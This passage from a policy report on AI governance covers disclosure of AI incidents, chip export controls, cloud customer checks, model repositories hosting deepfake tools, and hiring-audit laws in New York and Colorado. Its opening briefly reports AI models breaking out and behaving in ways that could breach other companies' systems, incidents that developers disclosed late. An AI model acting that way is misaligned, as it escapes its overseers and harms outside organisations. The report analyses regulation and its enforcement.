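Late disclosure is the clearest problem in the 2026 record. OpenAI and other developers often disclosed breakouts weeks or months late, sometimes only after independent researchers had found them, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. OpenAI adopted a more open disclosure policy in September, but this is a company policy that it can change.

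The companies have also tried to shape the rules. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that industry lobbying had weakened SB 53. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that supported the bill, says OpenAI asked Governor Newsom to exempt companies that work with the federal government on testing, and sent a sheriff's deputy to his home with a subpoena for his messages about the bill. In The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*, OpenAI denies opposing the bill and says the subpoena concerned its separate lawsuit with Elon Musk.

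By August 2026, OpenAI was asking California to strengthen SB 53 by requiring developers to monitor models during training and testing for behavior that could breach another company's systems, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. This requirement would close much of the gap the July attack exposed. A company can support a good rule partly because rivals will struggle to meet it, but the legislature could limit that effect by applying the requirement only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue.

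People also move between the regulators and the companies they regulate. Of those who worked on the Carnegie report, Michael Chen has since joined the Office of Emergency Services and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar has joined Anthropic. Dean Ball, who advised on the report and co-wrote the main case for entity-based rules, is now at OpenAI. A regulator who might later work for one of five or six companies has a reason to stay on good terms with them, though these moves don't prove bias, and a state that wants competent staff has few people to recruit.

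California's budget also depends on AI investment. Companies in the state attracted $366 billion of AI-related venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The money helped turn a deficit into a surplus. Bonta still sued OpenAI, which is the best evidence that regulatory capture in California is far from complete. Attorneys general in other states have less at stake.

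Some executives would prefer the industry to police itself under official supervision. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a body modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that oversees American stockbrokers, and Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Satya Nadella praised the idea. Ramzanali and Lenhart reply that FINRA enforces laws Congress wrote and answers to the Securities and Exchange Commission, and AI has no equivalent of either. Public alternatives are still at an early stage. California will soon start to designate independent organisations that verify AI risks, and Illinois's audits begin in 2028. In September, the lawmakers who wrote the California, New York and Illinois laws called on the companies to agree among themselves, with independent verification, to slow development until safety research catches up, which none of the three laws gives a state the power to require.

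## How controls on chip sellers and cloud hosts have worked

The export law that the Commerce Department used against Anthropic in June mainly governs physical goods, including AI chips. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022, so it has years of experience enforcing a rule at the start of the AI supply chain. These controls are meant to keep computing power from rival states and impose no safety duties on lawful buyers, so the record of the controls is good evidence about enforcement but hardly any about safety.

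### Who needs a licence

Whether a seller needs a licence depends mainly on where the chips are going and where the buyer's ultimate parent company is based. The strictest rules cover 22 countries under American arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran, as Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) explains. The table shows the main rules as of early December 2026. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) and Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describe the rule behind the last three rows, which took effect on November 19.

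| Destination or buyer | Licence rule |
|---|---|
| China or Macau, chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200 | Case by case, if the seller meets a list of conditions |
| China, Macau or another embargoed country, other sales | Presumption of denial |
| A company anywhere whose parent is based in one of those places | Presumption of denial |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | Case by case; no licence for American-owned buyers if the seller files monthly reports |
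| United Arab Emirates | Licence required, except for deals among approved companies |
| A data centre in any country that gives companies from embargoed countries more than a set amount of computing power | Case by case |

BIS measures a chip by its *total processing performance*, or TPP, which is its peak speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles. An H100 working with 16-bit numbers has a TPP of about 15,800.

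BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced the case-by-case review for China in January 2026, loosening the controls on chips with a TPP below 21,000. The seller must certify that American customers will not have to wait longer for their orders, and that shipments to China and Macau will not exceed half of what it ships to American users. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment. The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers, and the application must list any remote users from China, Russia and six other places.

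BIS expected about 100 extra applications a year and estimated the added paperwork at 28.3 hours in total, or 17 minutes each. That can only cover filling in the form, not meeting the conditions. The small number of applications shows how few sellers the rule affects. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Nvidia has since stopped selling licensed H200s to China.

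### Checks, staff and penalties

BIS can visit a buyer before it grants a licence or after the goods arrive. In the fiscal year that ended in September 2025 it made 1,840 such checks in 73 countries, all but 54 of them after shipment, according to Mondaq's *BIS FY2025 Annual Report Signals Major Increase In Export Enforcement*. Officers stationed at embassies and consulates carried out about 88% of all the checks. Axios (2025) reported that BIS had 12 of these officers in June 2025. If that number held all year, they averaged about 135 checks each. The total covers every kind of controlled export, so fewer checks involved AI chips. A visit can confirm that chips are in the right place that day, but the owner could move them later.

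The export enforcement staff is small for a worldwide task. Heritage Foundation's *The $122 Million That Can Protect America's Technological Edge* counts 247 people. GAO, Congress's audit agency, found that BIS's funded positions rose from 403 to 585 between 2013 and 2024, but that the bureau had no long-term plan for how many people it needed. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told Congress that investigators had more cases and leads than they could handle, as Mondaq's *Export Controls Are Entering A New Era* (2026) reports. The administration asked Congress to raise enforcement funding from $122 million to $301 million for fiscal 2027 and the number of officers abroad from 25 to more than 65. Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides* notes that the request does not mention the backlog of licence applications or better guidance for exporters.

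Penalties have grown much faster than the staff. Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*, called earlier penalties "anemic", and the total rose from about $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. In the largest recent cases, Applied Materials settled for $252 million over chipmaking equipment, and Cadence paid a $95 million administrative penalty over chip-design software and hardware. Neither case involved sales of AI chips. Both are established companies with money and a reputation to lose, which makes them easier to punish than an intermediary with few assets.

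The maximum fine is about $374,000 or twice the value of the illegal sale, and an administration official quoted in Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls* called such fines "not enough to punish and deter bad actors". The deterrence formula for downstream inspections shows why he may be right. If the fine is twice the value of the chips, and the dealer's profit is a share *m* of that value, deterrence requires:

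chance of detection × 2 ≥ *m*

Fines would deter a dealer making a 50% profit only if the dealer faced at least a one-in-four chance of detection and had enough money to pay. The threat of prison also helps deter anyone American prosecutors can reach.

### How much gets through

In November 2025 the Justice Department indicted three Chinese nationals on charges of smuggling advanced chips. In March 2026 it charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reported that month that prosecutors had charged a co-founder of Supermicro, an American company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. If prosecutors prove these charges, the diversion involved people inside the legitimate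 supply chain as well as outsiders.

Estimates of the total value of smuggled AI chips are rough. ARI (2026), which argues for a larger BIS budget, says Justice Department cases have revealed billions of dollars' worth. According to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, Senator Mike Rounds's office cites reports of at least eight Chinese smuggling networks with transactions above $100 million each, or at least $800 million in total. Both ARI and Rounds's office want stricter enforcement. Their figures cover only cases that came to light, so it isn't possible to work out from them what share of diverted chips BIS catches. A rise in prosecutions could result from more smuggling or from better policing.

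Even a modest leak of chips could matter. At an assumed price of $30,000 a chip, $1 billion buys about 33,000 chips. If they matched the H100 and one company put them all in a single data centre, it could complete a 10^25 FLOP training run in a week. The same chips scattered among many small buyers would be much less useful for training a frontier model, though they could still run one.

The controls probably do slow Chinese developers, because smuggled chips cost more and come without the manufacturer's support. But they limit developers' computing power, and only indirectly what their models can do. Kimi K2.5 roughly matched GPT-5 on far less compute, while a House committee concluded that DeepSeek had used restricted Nvidia chips. Outsiders therefore cannot easily tell how much of Chinese progress comes from leaks in the controls and how much from efficient training.

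### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS published a much broader rule. The Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, required a licence to export advanced AI chips anywhere in the world but relaxed that requirement for favoured countries and companies. According to ST&R, the rule aimed to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while supplying chips to buyers who accepted security conditions. Most of its requirements were due to apply from May 15, 2025.

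The rule sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies faced few restrictions, and countries such as China faced severe ones. Most others fell in the middle, with limits on how many chips each country could receive. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) describes two ways for a data-centre company to gain approval in advance:

- **Universal authorisation** let a company equip data centres in many countries, with limits on how it could spread its computing power among them.
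- **National authorisation** covered data centres in a particular country, with a cap on the chips the holder could receive there.

Both came with security conditions. The rule also controlled exports of the weights of advanced closed models, so it covered the chip, cloud and model layers.

Small orders were exempt. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) puts the exemption at more than 24 million TPP, or over 1,500 H100s, which would have spared hospitals, universities and most ordinary businesses. The burden would probably have been heaviest for a regional cloud company in a middle-tier country, which might need too many chips for the exemption but lack the staff to win and keep an authorisation, and which had far fewer lawyers than its American competitors.

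The chip industry objected to the rule's complexity. SIA (2025), the trade association whose members include Nvidia, told BIS that parts of the rule were impractical. According to Wiley Rein's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Guidance* (2025), American AI companies and allied governments also argued that it could weaken competitiveness and innovation. In May 2025, days before the main compliance date, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS's reasons included the burden on industry and the harm to diplomatic relations from giving trading partners "second-tier" status, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course On AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). BIS formally rescinded the rule on November 19, 2026.

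Because BIS never enforced the rule, nobody knows whether country limits would have reduced diversion. Its history is better evidence about politics, because the worldwide licence requirement led allied governments and lawful buyers to oppose the rule, although BIS was not worried about them. The replacement lists five countries with a high risk of diversion, plus the United Arab Emirates, and exempts many American-owned buyers. Diverters may respond by moving to unlisted countries, although the Commerce Secretary can add more to the list.

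### Checking where chips are

The Chip Security Act would require chipmakers to include a way to check the location of exported AI chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026. The bill leaves the method to the Commerce Department, which could choose inspections, statements from companies or signals sent by the chips. ZDNet Korea reported that the committee's version did not require location tracking or a remote shut-off switch and accepted some existing security practices.

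One kind of signal check measures how long a chip takes to answer a message from a server in a known place. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so the reply time limits how far away the chip can be:

maximum distance in kilometres = 200 × reply time in milliseconds ÷ 2

A reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of the server, which is precise enough to distinguish Singapore from Shanghai. A slow reply is weak evidence that the chip is farther away, because a poor connection can also cause a delay.

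The semiconductor association opposed the bill in March and called such requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia representatives told him privately that chip tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing and wants the bill to pass, so his account alone is weak evidence. At the end of November, though, Nvidia announced that it would require *neoclouds* outside the United States (newer cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can locate processors for government audits. This makes it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible when customers cooperate, though it may work less well when a customer wants to hide the chips.

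The effectiveness of inspections would also depend on the details. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the March text allows "periodic" audits, which a dishonest owner could prepare for, and gives the department up to a year to impose any mechanism. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the objection to periodic audits is sound because much of an inspection's value comes from surprise.

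By early December, congressional leaders had agreed to attach the Chip Security Act and the AI Overwatch Act to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months. Neither act was yet law. A separate bill, which had passed the Senate but still needed the House's approval, would pay whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the fines that result from their information, which could help a small enforcement staff find cases.

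### Renting computing power across a border

BIS decided in 2009, and repeated in 2014, that renting out computing power was not an export because nothing crossed a border, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Chinese companies that could not buy advanced American chips could therefore rent them in data centres in other countries.

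The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS explicit power over this kind of access. The House passed it 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), but the Senate had not passed it by mid-November. The AI Overwatch Act contains similar provisions, so the defence bill may settle the matter first.

Without waiting for Congress, BIS issued a rule in November that requires a licence when a supplier knows that chips will go to a data centre that gives companies from embargoed countries access to more than 12 million TPP. That is about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). A customer using 750 H100s would need about ten months to reach 10^25 FLOP, or six months for a run the size of Kimi K2.5's. BIS adds up capacity across data centres that operate as one system.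 The rule exempts computing used only for systems that recommend products or content, provided someone reports the arrangement.

The rule also applies to chips already installed. If a foreign data centre starts renting more than the permitted amount to a Chinese company, BIS treats the change as a new transfer that needs a licence. Data centres that already do so have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get one. WilmerHale doubts that existing law clearly allows all of this, partly because BIS supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently believing it needed new powers. A court could therefore narrow the rule unless Congress acts. BIS is taking comments until January 19, and the rule has no enforcement record yet.

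### What a know-your-customer duty asks of a host

The November rule is the closest the United States has come to a know-your-customer duty for cloud hosts. Egan and Heim, whose work Ansari summarises, had argued for a duty aimed at AI development, under which the government would require hosts to check customers who train advanced models. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American hosts verify foreign customers and report when one trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The department had not finished this rule either when President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order.

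A complete duty has five steps. Suppose a customer asks a host for 2,000 H100s.

1. **Identify the customer.** The name on the contract is not enough. The host must find out who owns or controls the customer, where its ultimate parent is based and whether it is renting on behalf of someone else. Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) lists similar questions under the November rule.
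2. **Detect a large training run.** Under the European Commission's assumptions, 2,000 H100s can perform about 7.7 × 10^24 operations in 90 days and just over 10^25 in 120. The host can therefore see before it signs the contract that a four-month rental could cross the EU threshold. The figure is an upper limit, since the customer may use the chips to answer requests instead of training.
3. **Keep records.** Under the November rule, chip suppliers must obtain and keep information on how foreign data centres screen their customers. If a data centre cannot or will not provide it, Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains, the supplier must treat this as a warning sign. The supplier then becomes a gatekeeper for the host.
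4. **Report.** The 2024 proposal would have had hosts tell the government about large foreign training runs. The November rule relies more on licence applications, which reveal the customer and the computing power before the service begins.
5. **Refuse or cut off service.** A host can do this quickly because the chips remain on its premises.

The November rule largely skips the second step, because its limit depends on the speed of the rented chips, regardless of how long they are rented. The 2,000 H100s would have a combined TPP of about 32 million and would exceed the limit on the first day, even for a one-week job. Combined TPP is easier to check than a FLOP total and harder to dispute, but the rule treats a small experiment like a year-long training run.

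### Chip sellers and cloud hosts as targets

Chip sales and cloud hosting both look like good places to regulate because a few companies hold much of the business. Nvidia alone can change the terms on which most AI chips are sold, as its tracking software shows. After the sale, however, chips pass through server makers, distributors and data-centre companies, and BIS has to know about all of them. A duty on Nvidia works only as far as Nvidia can tell who its customers sell to, and Nvidia earns money from every sale it allows.

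In mid-November, Nvidia indicated that it would not supply customers who rent more than half of their chips to Chinese companies, according to ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*. Under that limit, a host with 10,000 H100s could rent 4,900 to Chinese companies, more than six times the number that now requires a licence from BIS. Nvidia's limit also rises with the size of the host, while BIS's threshold is fixed.

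Cloud hosts keep control of their chips, but many hosts are small. Large cloud companies already have compliance departments, while a firm with 1,000 chips must research each customer's ownership with a handful of staff or turn away customers whose papers are unclear. Official help is also getting scarcer. *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026) describes a Commerce Department that emphasises enforcement and engages less with industry, which matters most to companies that cannot afford outside lawyers.

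Other governments could share the checking. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. Officials could then compare the two and notice a data centre that uses far less electricity than its declared chips should need. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, go much further, proposing a worldwide chip registry, customer checks and reviews of computing logs as part of a system for halting dangerous training runs. They acknowledge that the political will and some of the technology do not yet exist.

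Privacy limits monitoring in a way that more staff would not fix. A host can ask who owns a customer without looking at the customer's work. But the November rule also covers a data centre that serves a permitted customer who is training models for a Chinese company or supplying them to one. The host cannot confirm this from bills and ownership papers, so it would have to rely on the customer's word or inspect code and data that the customer has good reason to keep secret. For customers who are using a model instead of training one, Ansari considers the law on monitoring much less developed than the technology.

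A safety rule would require knowing more about customers than export controls do. BIS can refuse a customer because of its nationality or owner, which a host can usually find out. A regulator worried about dangerous models would have to distinguish among customers who are all allowed to rent the chips, based on how they use them.

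## How controls on model repositories, deployers and users have worked

Repositories, deployers and users are closer to the harm a model does than chip sellers and cloud hosts are, but rules for them have had very uneven results. Companies have tended to act when outsiders could see a violation and a prosecutor or business partner was ready to respond, and to do little when the rule let them decide whether it applied.

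### What a repository can do, and what it cannot know

*Moderating Model Marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2023) compares three sites where people share AI models: Hugging Face, Microsoft's software site GitHub, and Civitai, which specialises in image generators. In its first case, from 2022, the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher fine-tuned an open language model on more than 130 million posts from a 4chan forum notorious for racist abuse. He let the model post there more than 30,000 times and uploaded it to Hugging Face, which had no policy on harmful models. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, first suggested keeping the model online with more warnings but without the option to run it in a browser. Staff found no licence or access rule that would limit the model to researchers, and eventually blocked all access.

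A host has several options short of deletion, but each has an obvious way around it.

| Measure | What it achieves | How people get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Delete or block the model | Stops new downloads from that site | Earlier copies still work, and their owners can upload them elsewhere |
| Switch off browser demos and one-click deployment | Keeps out casual users | Download the file and run it on another machine |
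| Require an account, contact details or a signed licence | Leaves some record of who took the file | Give false details, which the sites do not verify |
| Admit only approved people | Lets the developer choose its users | One approved person leaks it, as happened with Meta's first LLaMA model |
| Ask for documentation | Reveals the declared purpose | Leave it out or lie |
| Scan images that users generate on the site | Catches some banned pictures | Generate them offline |

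Deciding when to use these measures is harder than applying them. A host could judge a model by what its maker intended, what people have done with it, or what it could do. Intent is the easiest to judge because the model's name and description often reveal it, but a careful uploader can disguise it. The host must rely on others for evidence of misuse because it cannot see what happens on other people's computers. Judging what a model could do takes tests that a small host cannot afford. Civitai, for example, reportedly had fewer than ten employees in 2023. The host may also be unable to see the training data, in which case it learns that a model can reproduce private or illegal material only after someone extracts it.

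Repositories still miss some clear cases. In 2019 GitHub removed copies of DeepNude, a program that turned photographs of clothed women into fake nudes. Gorwa and Veale found several versions on the site in the autumn of 2023, although GitHub's policy appeared to forbid them.

### What the law asks of a host

Most legal duties on hosts begin when they receive a notice. Under European law, a host becomes liable for illegal content if it knows about a specific item and does not quickly remove it or block access. American law shields hosts from liability for most of what users post, with copyright as the main exception. The EU's heaviest duties for online platforms start at 45 million monthly EU users, and GitHub reported 11 to 12 million in 2023. The AI Act barely addresses model repositories, though Gorwa and Veale note that regulators can order takedowns under a related product-safety law.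 California's duty on repositories, in AB 853, has not yet taken effect.

Takedown notices work better for pirated films than for models. A host can compare a film with the original, but it may need a scientific test to confirm that a model can produce something illegal. Gorwa and Veale propose standard "evidence packs" telling complainants what to submit. These would help with individual complaints, but someone would still have to find the harmful model first.

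Hosts also remove things they should have kept. In 2020 the American recording industry demanded that GitHub take down youtube-dl, a tool for downloading online videos. GitHub complied, took legal advice, and restored the tool after a public outcry. It then set up a $1 million fund to defend developers against similar demands and lobbied for broader exemptions from the copyright rule behind the demand.

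Hugging Face has been readier than GitHub to remove material on its own authority. In 2023 it took down a model that imitated Xi Jinping's singing voice, because the licence of one underlying component forbade political use. In 2021 GitHub had refused a Chinese industry body's request to remove similar tools worldwide. Hugging Face was inconsistent, however, and left comparable models of the American president online, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi But Not of Biden*. A law that made hosts liable for any harmful model would probably lead to more removals of this kind, because deleting a file takes less work than investigating it.

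GitHub and Hugging Face prefer light legal duties and have campaigned together on open-source policy. Operators of model repositories protested that the draft AI Act misunderstood how people develop open-source software. Hugging Face has promoted licences that forbid certain uses of a model, such as predicting who will commit crimes. These licences put the duty on the user, but Gorwa and Veale doubt that they help much, because someone still has to enforce them and usually only the host can.

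### Sexual deepfakes

The best data on repositories concern models that generate images of real people. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found that at the end of 2024 Civitai hosted 34,439 models that their uploaders had tagged "Celebrity", with about 14.9 million downloads in total. Most were *LoRAs*, small files that adjust a larger image model. Making one can take as few as 20 photographs and 15 minutes on a good home computer. Some of the people depicted were little known, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

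The researchers then checked 15,349 of the more popular variants of two image models by hand. They classed 1,884 of the 10,191 on Civitai as deepfake models (18%), compared with 197 of the 5,158 on Hugging Face (4%). About 96% of the deepfake models depicted women. Differences in the sites' rules might explain part of the gap. Hugging Face banned content published without the consent of the people shown. Civitai banned suggestive pictures of real people but not the models that could make them, so an uploader could comply by choosing a modest sample image. The comparison is rough because the researchers looked only at LoRAs on Civitai but at a wider range of models on Hugging Face.

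Civitai's rule on children was stricter, and the site appears to have enforced it. It reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child abuse images and removing five to ten such models a month. Hawkins and colleagues found no models there designed to make realistic pictures of minors, though a search of names and tags would miss some, because uploaders of illegal models have good reason not to label them. Even so, the contrast suggests that hosts can do much more to keep out a category of model when they treat it as clearly criminal.

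Hosts could also act against accounts instead of files. All the celebrity models came from only 2,804 users, one of whom had uploaded 975. The 1,407 users who had uploaded more than one model accounted for 96% of the total. Investigating 1,400 accounts is manageable, even for a small firm. Banned users can open new accounts, but they would have to rebuild their audience each time.

Commercial pressure finally changed Civitai's policy. In May 2025 it banned models of real people, citing pressure from payment processors and new laws in America and Europe, as 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reported. A rival, Tensor.Art, restricted pornographic and celebrity models for the same commercial reason, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*. Payment companies fit Kraakman's description of an effective gatekeeper.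 A site that depends on card payments has few alternatives to these companies, and a threat to cut off service takes effect at once. But no legislature chose them for this job, and they could use the same power against lawful material that embarrasses them.

The models remained available after the ban. Users had downloaded them before they disappeared, and 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found more than 5,000 of them on Hugging Face that summer. Uploaders had little trouble moving them there, though Hugging Face was a bigger site with a stricter written policy. Civitai itself still displayed old requests for deepfakes and the responses to them, according to Biometric Update's *AI platforms flippant about stopping deepfake porn; authorities stepping in*.

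Hugging Face removed some models after journalists reported them. In June 2026, Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* described one user who offered more than a dozen tools for making fake nudes of political figures, including members of Congress. The tools' filenames linked them to an image model used mainly for pornography. Most of the accounts identified in an earlier investigation were apparently still open. A simple filename search would have found much of this material without subtle judgements about intent.

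A study by the European nonprofit AI Forensics tested tools hosted on Spaces, Hugging Face's cloud service. It gave the nine most popular image editors an AI-generated picture of a woman and asked for the same picture "but topless". Seven complied, as Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes* (2026) reports, and only 3% of all the Spaces the study audited moderated their output. The group also put up an image editor that was not advertised as adult and that recorded requests without producing pictures. In one week it received 1,081 requests. Of these, 73% were sexual, and 6.7% of the sexual requests, about 53, targeted a minor.

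One test with one prompt does not measure the whole site, and an editor without visible filters may attract people who want an unfiltered tool. The study is still more damaging to Hugging Face than the re-uploaded files are. The company loses control of a model once someone downloads it, but a Space runs on machines the company controls, so it could filter the output or shut the tool down. It largely relies on the tools' developers to add safeguards, according to NDTV Profit's *Hugging Face Hosting AI Models Used For Non-Consensual Intimate Imagery, Study Finds*. A legal duty to filter would be much easier to justify for this hosted service than for file storage.

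### New York City's audits of hiring tools

For deployers, the best-measured rule is New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023. An employer that uses an automated tool to help choose whom to hire or promote must have an independent auditor test it for race and sex bias every year, publish the results and tell applicants about the tool. The central figure in each audit is the impact ratio:

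impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most-selected group

If a tool passes 50 of 100 men and 35 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.35 ÷ 0.50, or 0.7. Auditors commonly treat anything below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. The city requires employers to publish the ratio but does not set a minimum.

*Null Compliance* (2024) measured compliance by having 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant would. They found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices from 13 (3.3%). Other counts were also low. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a finding that employers published only 19 audits in the law's first six months, and Gerchick et al. (2025) found only 44 reports, covering 116 audits, by early November 2024.

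These figures do not prove that 95% of employers broke the law. Some use no such tool, and others have decided that the law does not cover theirs, for instance because a recruiter also weighs other evidence. Employers make that decision themselves, and outsiders cannot easily check it. The study uses the term "null compliance" because a missing audit could mean that the employer is exempt, mistaken or breaking the law. An employer with a poor ratio also has a reason to read the law narrowly, since publishing the figure might help a rejected applicant sue.

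The city did little to resolve the doubt. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the city's AI hiring law. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff found at least 17 instances of potential non-compliance at the same companies, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). This is strong evidence that the department's reviews were poor, though it doesn't give a violation rate because one company may account for several instances. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the handling of complaints.

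The agency had particular trouble when an employer disclosed nothing, according to the comptroller's announcement, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). The design is as much at fault as the staff, because the only public evidence that an employer uses a tool is the notice the employer is supposed to post. Without that notice, applicants don't know that software screened them and have no basis for a complaint. Even when a notice is posted, job seekers cannot be expected to find or use it, according to Consumer Reports' *New Research*, which describes a study conducted with Cornell University and the Data & Society Research Institute.

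The agency has promised to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, expect stricter enforcement, though their firm, DCI Consulting, sells these audits and would gain from it. DCI produced about a fifth of the published reports, and DCI and two other firms together produced more than half, according to AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 statistics*. A regulator who wanted better audits could therefore start with those three firms, but would still have no way to reach employers that never hired an auditor.

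### Colorado's law, from 2024 to the present

Colorado passed a more ambitious law in 2024, Senate Bill 24-205, but has not yet enforced it. The law required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination when AI played a substantial part in decisions about jobs, schooling, housing, loans, insurance or health care. It also required deployers to run a risk management programme, assess the system's impact every year and explain decisions to the people affected.

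| Date | What happened | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | The governor signs the law, to start in February 2026 | |
| August 2025 | Legislature delays the start to June 30, 2026 | No agreement on amendments, especially on developers' responsibility |
| April 2026 | State agrees in court not to enforce the law for now | xAI's lawsuit, and a replacement bill on the way |
| May 2026 | New law, SB 26-189, replaces the old one, to start on January 1, 2027 | Compromise in a working group, under federal pressure |
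| November 2026 | State adopts detailed rules | Required by the new law |

Business groups had complained about the first version since its passage, and Governor Jared Polis shared their worry that it would hold back innovation. He called a special session in August 2025. *In Delaying Its AI Law, Colorado Shows Tech Lobby's Power* (Oduro, 2025) describes two rival bills, one backed by industry and one by consumer advocates. The advocates' bill reduced the obligations on local businesses but held developers responsible for the effects of their systems, and talks broke down over that point. Oduro supports the original law and blames lobbying for the delay. Another possible explanation is that the sponsors had never settled how to divide responsibility between developers and deployers, a hard question in any layered regime.

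In April 2026 Elon Musk's xAI sued. Cahill (2026), in *xAI Sues To Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date*, sets out its four constitutional claims:

- The law forced the company to change what its chatbot says and to publish statements against its will.
- It regulated work done entirely outside Colorado.
- Its key terms were too vague.
- It treated people unequally, because it allowed differences in treatment meant to increase diversity.

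The Justice Department joined the case two weeks later. The judge only approved an arrangement that both sides requested, as Mondaq's *Colorado AI Law In Flux* (2026) explains, although some headlines said that a court had blocked the law. xAI would wait for the state's new rules before asking for an injunction, and the attorney general would not enforce the law until 14 days after a ruling on that request. No judge has decided whether any of the four claims is right, so the case does little to settle whether a state may impose such duties.

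The replacement drops the duty of care, the risk programme and the yearly assessment. Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026) lists what remains. Developers must tell deployers what a system is for, what kinds of data trained it and where it falls short. Deployers must notify people before using the system. If a decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to explain it and the system's role in it. The person can then ask for the name of the tool, correct wrong data and, where commercially reasonable, request a review by a human who can overrule the software.

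The new law is lighter, but small firms lost the exemption they had under the old one, according to National Law Review's *Colorado’s SB 26-189* (2026). Violations can carry penalties of up to $20,000 each, and only the attorney general can bring a case. According to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*, developers and deployers sued for discrimination now each pay according to their fault, and a developer is liable only for uses that it intended, marketed or agreed to by contract. Under the old law, either could have had to pay the whole sum. The change is a sensible answer to the question that caused the 2025 talks to fail, although a deployer may struggle to prove what the developer knew.

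Colorado's test for coverage could repeat New York's problem, because the deployer will usually be the first to judge whether its tool is covered. The law applies only when a tool "materially influences" a decision. Mondaq's *Colorado’s Proposed ADMT Rules* (2026) explains that the tool's output must be more than a trivial factor and must also affect the outcome. The explanation owed to a rejected applicant should produce better complaints than New York's website notices, because it goes to the person with the strongest reason to object. But a deployer that decides its tool is not covered will not send one. The law would mostly not apply to the clinic with the medical chatbot, since it generally exempts organisations covered by the federal health privacy act, and advice about a dosage is not a decision about access to care.

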